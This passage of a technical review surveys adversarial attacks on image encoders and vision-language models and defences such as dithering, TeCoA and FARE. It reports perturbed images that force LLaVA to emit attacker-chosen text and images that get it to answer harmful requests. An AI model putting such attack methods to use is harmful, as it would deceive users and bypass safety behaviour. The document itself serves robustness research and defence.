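Converting a colourful picture to greyscale changes many pixel values by far more than 3/255 but barely moves the vector. PGD changes the pixels much less but moves the vector much further. Rotation also moves the vector a long way, yet most answers stay correct, which suggests that the direction of the movement matters as well as its size.

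The same encoder also failed on other tasks. When attacks targeted each task specifically, the score for outlining objects fell from 79.26 to 10.5, and the typical error in estimating distances rose from 0.55 to 6.41.

### Larger encoders under the same attack

*Dithering Defense* (Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues, 2026) provides the cleanest comparison of model sizes. The researchers attacked three DINOv2 models with the same settings, 50 steps at ℓ∞ ε = 3/255. The models had to find other photographs of the Oxford building shown in a picture, and were scored by mean average precision, which is 100 when every relevant photograph ranks above all the others. The attack pushed the picture's vector away from its original position. SIA is a variant of PGD that averages gradients over randomly transformed copies of the picture so that the perturbation survives later processing.

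| DINOv2 model | Parameters | Clean score | PGD | SIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/14 | 21M | 84.46 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| ViT-B/14 | 86M | 88.17 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| ViT-L/14 | 300M | 88.91 | 0.46 | 1.56 |

Fourteen times as many parameters gave DINOv2 no useful protection, but the scores are so close to zero that they could hide a small advantage. Large supervised classifiers looked just as defenceless at the usual perturbation budgets, and differences between them appeared only at around 0.5/255. Testing DINOv2 at similarly small budgets might show that the largest model takes a slightly bigger perturbation to fool.

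Size did help once dithering had removed most of the perturbation. Belousov and colleagues dithered each picture before passing it to the encoder, rounding every colour value to one of a few levels and spreading the rounding error over neighbouring pixels. This breaks up the fine pattern of an attack. With three levels per colour, the score under SIA recovered to 72.03 for the smallest model, 82.76 for the middle one and 88.85 for the largest.

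The attacks on the two larger models did not account for the dithering. Attacks adapted to it lowered the smallest model's score from 72.03 to 67.59, but these may also have been weak. Dithering has no useful gradient, so the attack has to approximate one. When it did so at every step, even an undefended model classified 91.61% of attacked images correctly, instead of 0.39%. The scores with dithering are therefore upper bounds, and a better attack might lower them considerably.

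For the CLIP family, the closest comparison varies the training data and keeps the size about the same. Zimmerli and colleagues tested two ViT-L/14 models from the MetaCLIP series, trained on different amounts of data, along with one that Apple trained on 2 billion strictly filtered images and EVA02-L/14. The average attack success rate was 24.0% against Apple's model, about the same as against the better MetaCLIP model, and 18.5% against EVA02. Zimmerli and colleagues attribute EVA02's lower rate to its mixture of data sources, but EVA02 also uses a modified transformer that starts from weights pretrained in another way, so the data may not be the whole reason. These were also average-case tests, which are weak evidence about worst-case attacks.

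### One perturbation for many images and encoders

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each picture. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that an attacker adds to every picture. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) made universal perturbations that also work on encoders not used to compute them.

Their method starts from random noise and makes one pass over ImageNet in batches of 1,024 pictures, which takes about 1,250 steps. At each step, it adds the current pattern to a batch and measures how similar each encoder's vectors are with and without the pattern. It then changes the pattern to lower the average similarity and clips it to ℓ∞ ε = 12/255. That limit is three times the usual one for ImageNet, but the pattern can't be tailored to individual pictures.

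Using every available encoder at every step would be slow, so the method picks a few each time. It gives encoder i the priority

$$R_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where R_i is a running average of the similarity that remains under attack, n_i is the number of times the method has picked this encoder, and n is the total number of picks. R_i is high for encoders that the pattern doesn't yet fool, and the square root favours encoders that the method has rarely used. With 16 encoders to choose from, using one per step worked about as well as using all 16, and took 0.3 GPU-days instead of 8.0.

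Huang and colleagues tested the patterns on nine other encoders, from a ResNet-50 to ViT-bigG/14. The table gives the share of clean accuracy lost to the pattern. For example, a loss of 63.4% would lower an encoder's accuracy from 70% to about 26%.

| Encoders to choose from | Loss on ImageNet | Average loss over eight datasets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.2% | 48.4% |
| 16 | 56.0% | 69.2% |
| 32 | 62.8% | 73.6% |
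| 64 | 63.4% | 75.6% |

Having many encoders matters more than how they are chosen. Picking at random from 16 encoders gave an average loss of 66.9%, only 2.3 points below the full method.

Four of the nine test encoders have close relatives in the set of 64 used for the attack, such as a MetaCLIP ViT-H/14 trained on the same data as the ViT-bigG/14. The other five test encoders are OpenAI's original CLIP models, and none of the 64 was trained on OpenAI's data. The published averages combine both groups, so the effect on an unrelated encoder could be smaller.

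ViT-H/14 models trained on large datasets were among the ten encoders that the method picked most often, while the smaller ViT-L/14 took only two of those places despite having many more entries in the set. Larger encoders therefore seem harder to fool with a shared pattern, but the DINOv2 results show that they are not necessarily harder to fool with a perturbation computed for them alone.

To people, many of the patterns look like buildings mixed with scraps of meaningless text. CLIP encoders match them with unrelated things, including cheese.

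### Systems that share an encoder

Many vision-language models, which take in an image and produce text, use a public image encoder that their developers leave unchanged. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both use OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, but with different language models. Schlarmann and colleagues attacked both systems by perturbing the input image, using gradients computed through the whole system. Perturbations of ℓ∞ size ε = 2/255 lowered the caption score (CIDEr) on COCO from 115.5 to 4.0 for LLaVA and from 79.7 to 1.5 for OpenFlamingo.

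The perturbations also transferred between the two systems. COCO images perturbed at 4/255 to attack OpenFlamingo lowered LLaVA's score to 25.5, and images perturbed to attack LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's to 8.3. This transfer almost disappeared when the group replaced the target's encoder with a version fine-tuned on attacked images. The attack therefore transfers mainly through the shared encoder.

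An attacker can also choose the caption a model produces. Schlarmann and colleagues chose six sentences, including a warning to sell stocks, and tried to make LLaVA produce each one for 25 unrelated photographs. All 150 attempts succeeded at a perturbation size of 2/255. The attack used 10,000 steps per image and succeeded much less often with 500.

An attacker needs access only to the encoder to cause errors. PaliGemma, a Google model, connects an unchanged SigLIP encoder to a language model. Belousov and colleagues perturbed images at ε = 3/255 to push SigLIP's image vectors away from their original positions, without using the language model. On yes-or-no questions, where guessing would give about 50%, accuracy fell from 95.94% to 82.44% under PGD and to 70.97% under SIA. On questions whose answers are neither yes/no nor a number, it fell from 77.12% to 51.79% and 32.70% respectively.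 The failure is partial, as one would expect from an attack that isn't optimized to change the answer.

How much damage a system inherits depends on its other parts. The next table shows how much of its COCO caption score each system lost to the strongest pattern from Huang and colleagues.

| System | Image encoder | Loss of caption score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo-3B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 53.3% |
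| LLaVA-7B | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 29.6% |
| BLIP2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1% |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6% |

The two systems in each pair use the same encoder, but one loses about twice as much as the other. Image size may explain part of the difference between BLIP2 and MiniGPT-4, because the group had to stretch the pattern further to fit MiniGPT-4's larger images.

Published results for the same kind of system vary even more with the strength of the attack. The table compares three tests of LLaVA on questions about images. All three use the ordinary CLIP encoder and ℓ∞ ε = 2/255.

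| Source | Test | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schlarmann and colleagues | VQAv2 | 74.5% | 2.9% |
| *Robust-LLaVA* | Average of three datasets | 57.8% | 19.5% |
| Fox and colleagues | VQAv2 | 87.4% | 80.4% |

Fox and colleagues attacked a larger LLaVA, with 13 billion parameters instead of 7 billion, but their attack took only five steps at this budget. Their own results show that it was too weak. At ε = 255/255, an attacker can replace the picture with any other, yet LLaVA still answered 51.4% of the questions correctly. Some questions are easy to guess without the picture, and the scoring accepted partial matches with any one of several human answers, but a strong attack with complete control of the picture should still lower accuracy much further.

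Attack strength also matters at larger budgets. Malik and colleagues found that an attack with a budget of 8/255 lowered LLaVA's COCO caption score from 121.3 on clean images to 6.3, and a stronger attack with the same budget lowered it to 1.6. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) also reports that LLaVA with ordinary CLIP fails almost completely at 8/255.

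The weak attack undermines the other main result from Fox and colleagues, that Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision is more robust than LLaVA. Llama has a larger encoder, a ViT-H/14 with 850 million parameters, and was trained on about 6 billion image-text pairs, so scale could explain the difference if the difference is real. But Llama's measured accuracy rose from 33.0% at 8/255 to 37.4% at 128/255. True robust accuracy can't rise with the budget, because the larger budget allows every perturbation that the smaller one does. Llama's clean accuracy was also only 42.8%, compared with the 75.2% that Meta reports, a gap that Fox and colleagues attribute mainly to their own setup.

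## Does a larger pretraining corpus help after adversarial fine-tuning?

The evidence shows no consistent benefit from a larger pretraining corpus. In the closest comparison, after adversarial training, networks pretrained on about ten times as many clean images scored within half a point of those pretrained on fewer, sometimes above and sometimes below. Pretraining helps, and so does using more images in adversarial training, but neither result shows that pretraining on more clean images makes the final model more robust.

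A proper test would compare two encoders with the same architecture and standard pretraining on corpora of different sizes. It would apply the same adversarial fine-tuning to both, on the same images, and evaluate them against the same attack. Published comparisons rarely meet these conditions, because developers who enlarge a corpus usually change other things too. A CLIP model is trained on hundreds of times as many images as an ImageNet classifier, but it is also trained on captions instead of labels, and its images were filtered differently.

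Testing both encoders the same way doesn't solve this. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) sets out conditions for a fair ranking that deliberately leave out architecture and training, so two encoders can meet them all and still differ in several ways that might explain the gap between them.

### Was the pretraining itself adversarial?

Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019), in *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, pretrained a WideResNet-28-10 on ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, then adversarially fine-tuned it on CIFAR for five epochs. Under PGD-20 at ℓ∞ ε = 8/255, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 57.4%, compared with 45.8% for a model adversarially trained from random weights. On CIFAR-100, pretraining raised accuracy under the same attack from 24.3% to 33.5%. Clean accuracy hardly changed on either dataset.

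However, the pretraining was adversarial too. Pretraining on clean images, or against attacks aimed at one class, did not produce substantial robustness. Most of the benefit was already in the pretrained features, since fine-tuning only the last layer gave 46.6% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than full adversarial training from scratch. The experiment therefore shows the value of adversarial training on more than a million extra images, much like the experiments that added photographs to CIFAR-10.

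The extra images did not have to closely resemble the target classes. When Hendrycks and colleagues removed the 153 ImageNet classes related to CIFAR-10 from a smaller network's pretraining set, its robust accuracy fell by only 1.04 points.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness*, compared ordinary and adversarial pretraining directly. They used self-supervised tasks, which need no labels because the images supply the answers. The three tasks were to predict how far a picture had been rotated, how its shuffled pieces fit together, and which patch belonged in a gap. They then kept the first three blocks of the pretrained ResNet-50 and adversarially fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-10.

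Without pretraining, the network reached 47.22% accuracy under PGD-20. Ordinary pretraining raised this to 50.42–50.95%, depending on the pretraining task, and adversarial pretraining raised it to 49.61–51.05%. Attacking the images during pretraining therefore made little difference to the final accuracy. Pretraining also cut fine-tuning from 99 epochs to between 45 and 60.

Pretraining and fine-tuning used the same CIFAR-10 images, so none of this gain came from a larger corpus. Singh and colleagues also found a gain on ImageNet, where starting from a network with standard training on the same images added 4.5 to 9.9 points. A good starting point evidently makes adversarial training easier even without new data.

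The two early studies seem to disagree about clean pretraining, but they fine-tuned very differently. Hendrycks and colleagues made five passes over the data with a small learning rate, while Chen and colleagues allowed up to 100 passes and started with a learning rate 100 times as high. Robustness after a short fine-tuning with a small learning rate probably depends on how robust the network already was, whereas a long fine-tuning with a higher rate can make the network robust even if it wasn't before.

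Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the pretraining corpus, using adversarial pretraining and images from the same ten classes:

| Pretraining images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (PGD-20) |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 85.29% | 49.64% |
| 50,000 | 85.26% | 49.66% |
| 150,000 | 85.18% | 50.61% |

The paper describes this as steady growth and suggests enlarging the unlabelled corpus further. But the first step added only 0.02 points, and the total gain of 0.97 points is hardly larger than the inconsistencies elsewhere in the study. For example, the paper gives the robust accuracy of the network pretrained on shuffled pieces as 49.61% in one place and 48.83% in another.

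### Ten times as many clean images

The cleanest test with ordinary pretraining is a side experiment by Singh and colleagues. They usually started from networks trained only on ImageNet, but for three runs they started from published networks trained first on ImageNet-21K, which is ten times larger, and then on ImageNet. The table gives robust accuracy at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255.

| Network | Adversarial training | Started from ImageNet | Started from ImageNet-21K, then ImageNet |
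|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 50 epochs | 46.5% | 46.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | 50 epochs | 50.0% | 49.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 300 epochs | 48.6% | 48.3% |

The largest of these differences amounts to 20 of the 5,000 test images. According to Singh and colleagues, Mo and colleagues found the same when they adversarially trained models on CIFAR-10 from the two kinds of starting weights.

This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, at least in this setting. Adversarial training made at least 50 passes over ImageNet, which could have overwritten much of what the network had learned in pretraining. A larger corpus might matter more when fine-tuning is short or uses a small dataset. The test also covers only a tenfold increase in corpus size, whereas web corpora are hundreds or thousands of times the size of ImageNet.

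In adversarial pretraining, by contrast, adding the same collection, ImageNet-21K, raised a ViT-L's robust accuracy by 1.4 points at equal compute. The networks and procedures differ, but the comparison fits the idea that extra images help mainly when the model has to classify them under attack.

### Small datasets and forty pretrained networks

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (Heuillet et al., 2025) fine-tuned 40 pretrained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets, where pretraining should matter most. The datasets included flowers, aircraft and satellite pictures, and each had between 1,020 and 6,922 training images. Fine-tuning used either plain adversarial training or TRADES, with ten-step attacks at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255.

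They tested each network on clean images, on images with common corruptions such as blur and snow, and under AutoAttack with ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets. Their overall score is the sum of the accuracies from these five tests on all six datasets, so dividing it by 30 gives an average accuracy. The next table shows that average after 50 epochs for the four architectures that had versions pretrained on both ImageNet and ImageNet-21K.

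| Network | TRADES, ImageNet | TRADES, ImageNet-21K | Plain, ImageNet | Plain, ImageNet-21K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 66.0% | 48.0% | 53.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 50.2% | 47.3% | 43.7% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.7% | 37.7% | 29.1% |
| ViT-S | 30.5% | 27.5% | 9.1% | 21.6% |

The larger corpus gave a higher average in three of the eight comparisons and a lower one in five. One of the three gains is doubtful because the ViT-S run with the smaller corpus probably failed. Its 9.1% average was the lowest of all 80 combinations of network and loss. Only ConvNeXt-B gained with both losses. Its size doesn't explain this, since ViT-B is about as large and lost 11 points with TRADES.

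Differences this large in opposite directions suggest that other details of the pretrained networks matter more than the number of images. For example, ConvNeXt-B's TRADES average dropped from 66.0% to 56.7% when ordinary training on ImageNet followed ImageNet-21K. Tuning may also have added noise, because the search for good settings was limited to 140 minutes of computing time per combination, which allowed fewer trials for slower networks.

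Two more versions of ConvNeXt-B allow a nearly controlled comparison at web scale. Both are CLIP-style models and, judging by their names, both processed 13 billion images in training. One was pretrained on LAION-2B, about 2 billion captioned web images, and the other on a smaller subset chosen for visual appeal. After fine-tuning with TRADES, the version pretrained on the full collection averaged 64.7% and the other 60.8%. With plain adversarial training, the averages were 51.4% and 48.4%.

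This is the best sign that a larger corpus can help. But when fine-tuning lasted only five epochs, the order reversed, with 15.4% for the full collection and 18.6% for the subset under TRADES. The filter changed the kind of pictures as well as their number. The version pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which has less than a hundredth of LAION-2B's images, did slightly better than either after 50 epochs of TRADES.

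All of these averages include two tests without an attacker, one on clean images and one on corrupted images. A network could therefore score higher by doing better on those two tests, without being any harder to attack.

### Robust and ordinary starting weights

The same study compared networks that had standard training on ImageNet with versions that had already gone through adversarial training there. With 50 epochs of TRADES, a robust start made a large difference for some networks and none for others:

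| Network | Ordinary start | Robust start |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S | 22.9% | 44.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 29.6% | 32.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 52.0% | 49.0% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 54.7% | 55.4% |
| ViT-B | 41.7% | 30.9% |

When fine-tuning lasted only five epochs or changed only the last layer, robustly pretrained networks took the top three places in a ranking that combined each network's position in every test. After 50 epochs, the best of them came ninth. This agrees with the contrast between the two early studies. According to Heuillet and colleagues, a 2024 study by Hua and colleagues also found that robust pretraining helps when only the last layer changes.

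The advantage after short fine-tuning depends on how the networks are ranked, though. After five epochs of TRADES, the ordinary ConvNeXt-B averaged 21.4% accuracy and the robust one 11.2%. At accuracies this low, a network could rank well on many tests and still be wrong most of the time.

### TeCoA: keep attacked images close to the right caption

Large web corpora matter most for CLIP and similar encoders, which people usually apply without training them on the task. Fine-tuning has to make these encoders more robust without erasing their ability to recognize things outside the fine-tuning set.

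The first method was text-guided contrastive adversarial training, or TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*. It applies adversarial training to CLIP's zero-shot classifier. With s_k as the scaled similarity between an image and the prompt for class k, and y as the correct class, the loss for one image is

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; -\ln \frac{\exp\big(s_y(x+\delta)\big)}{\sum_k \exp\big(s_k(x+\delta)\big)}.$$

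The procedure has three steps:

1. Encode a prompt for each class in the fine-tuning set, using CLIP's text encoder, which stays frozen.
2. Use PGD to find a perturbation that makes the correct prompt look unlikely.
3. Update the image encoder so that the attacked image moves back towards the correct prompt and away from the others.

Mao and colleagues reported that robustness improved by an average of more than 31 points over ordinary CLIP on ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Their setup was mild by later standards. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) describes it as two-step PGD at ε = 1/255 for ten epochs. It also notes that ten-step PGD with a different optimiser gives better results after two epochs.

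### FARE: keep attacked images close to their original vectors

Schlarmann and colleagues pointed out two weaknesses in TeCoA. Its loss only compares images with the class names in the fine-tuning set, so the encoder can change in ways that hurt its performance on everything else. The loss also uses cosine similarity, which ignores the length of a vector. TeCoA could triple the length of an image's vector without changing its loss, but a system such as LLaVA uses the raw vector and would receive an input unlike any it was trained on.

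Their alternative, Fine-tuning for Adversarially Robust Embeddings (FARE), uses neither labels nor text. It keeps a frozen copy of the original encoder, φ_orig, and trains the new encoder φ with the loss

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\; \big\|\phi(x+\delta) - \phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2.$$

The frozen encoder computes a vector for each clean image. PGD then searches for the perturbation that moves the new encoder's vector furthest from the frozen encoder's, and the weight update reduces that distance. Because δ = 0 is an allowed perturbation, a small loss also means that clean images keep nearly the same vectors as before.

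Schlarmann and colleagues proved that moving a vector of length r by a distance d changes its similarity to any caption by at most 2d/r. If r is 10 and an attack can move the vector by at most 0.15, each similarity changes by at most 0.03. The attack could at most lower the similarity to "airplane" from 0.27 to 0.24 and raise the similarity to "frog" from 0.20 to 0.23, which isn't enough to change the answer.

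### Accuracy before and after fine-tuning

Schlarmann and colleagues applied both methods to OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14, training for two epochs on ImageNet with ten-step PGD. The next table compares the results with those for ordinary CLIP. The attack is the same as before, and the last three columns show averages over the same 13 other datasets.

| Method and training ε | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Others, clean | Others, 2/255 | Others, 4/255 |
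|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary CLIP) | 74.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 62.3% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 46.1% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 60.6% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 52.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

TeCoA is much better on ImageNet because it trains on ImageNet's labels. On the other datasets, FARE keeps about 7 points more clean accuracy, and the two methods are about equally robust when trained and attacked at 4/255. FARE's half-point lead in robust accuracy comes from PCAM, a two-class set of medical images on which neither model does better than guessing. Without PCAM, average robust accuracy is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA.

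Fine-tuning on ImageNet damages some of what CLIP learned from the web. Accuracy on clean pictures of car models fell from 77.9% to 63.8% with FARE and 37.9% with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255. On satellite images, it fell from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and 22.5% with TeCoA. If a larger corpus mainly teaches an encoder about more kinds of things, fine-tuning that erases this knowledge would hide the corpus's benefit.

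Later methods try to limit the damage. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) extends TeCoA with guidance from the original model and fine-tunes on TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes at 64 by 64 pixels, according to *Quality Text, Robust Vision*. Scores from encoders fine-tuned on TinyImageNet aren't comparable with scores from encoders fine-tuned on all of ImageNet, even when both started from the same CLIP model.

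### What LLaVA loses with a robust encoder

The robust encoders can replace ordinary CLIP in LLaVA without retraining the language model. The table shows how much performance LLaVA loses on clean images and gains on images attacked at ℓ∞ ε = 4/255, using encoders fine-tuned at that budget. The last column is a score for correctly stating whether an object is in an unattacked image, so a lower value means more errors, such as reporting objects that aren't there.

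| Encoder | COCO captions, clean | COCO captions, attacked | VQAv2 questions, clean | VQAv2 questions, attacked | Object score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% | 84.5 |
| TeCoA | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% | 72.2 |
| FARE | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% | 76.3 |

FARE's scores fall less than TeCoA's on every clean test. On science questions with pictures, which need some reasoning, ordinary CLIP scored 64.5%, FARE 62.3% and TeCoA 59.9%.

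Both robust encoders also stopped all 150 attempts to make LLaVA produce a sentence of the attacker's choice at ε = 4/255. They gave some protection against images designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. At ε = 16/255, such images worked for 24 of 40 requests with ordinary CLIP, 15 with FARE and 14 with TeCoA. LLaVA answered 12 to 14 of the 40 even with an unaltered image. Schlarmann and colleagues warn that this last test may overestimate robustness because stronger attacks could appear.

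TeCoA and FARE protect only the image encoder. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) argues that CLIP also needs a robust text encoder, and develops a similar fine-tuning loss for text. When a system compares images with text from users, an attacker could alter either one, and a robust image encoder protects only against altered images.

### The missing experiment

All the TeCoA and FARE results above come from fine-tuning the same CLIP model, which was trained on 400 million images, so they can't show whether a larger corpus would have helped. Two existing MetaCLIP models, trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images, would be suitable for testing this. Zimmerli and colleagues compared them, but without adversarial fine-tuning.

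A controlled experiment would fine-tune both models with FARE, using the same images, number of steps and ε, and then run AutoAttack on ImageNet and on datasets outside it. Several other choices would affect how much it could show:

- Each fine-tuning run would need a few repeats, since the effects measured so far are often below one point.
- Both short and long fine-tuning would be necessary, because the starting weights seem to matter less as fine-tuning goes on.
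- The two encoders should have processed the same total number of images in pretraining. Otherwise the larger corpus might win only because of longer training.
- A third encoder, pretrained on attacked images from the larger corpus, would show how much of any benefit requires the attack.

The results should also separate robustness from accuracy on clean images. FARE trains an encoder to keep its vectors for attacked images close to the original encoder's vectors for the clean images, so an original encoder that classifies more clean images correctly provides a better target. The model trained on 2.5 billion images could end up with higher robust accuracy even if attacks overturned the same share of its correct answers. On ImageNet, attacks at 4/255 overturn about 53% of the correct answers of the FARE model trained at that budget, lowering its accuracy from 70.4% to 33.3%.

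The main comparison would take little compute. Two epochs on ImageNet amount to about 0.02% of the 12.8 billion images that CLIP processed in training, and the ten attack steps bring the total to about 0.2% of CLIP's training compute. The third encoder would take far more compute, because its pretraining would have to include attacks from the start.
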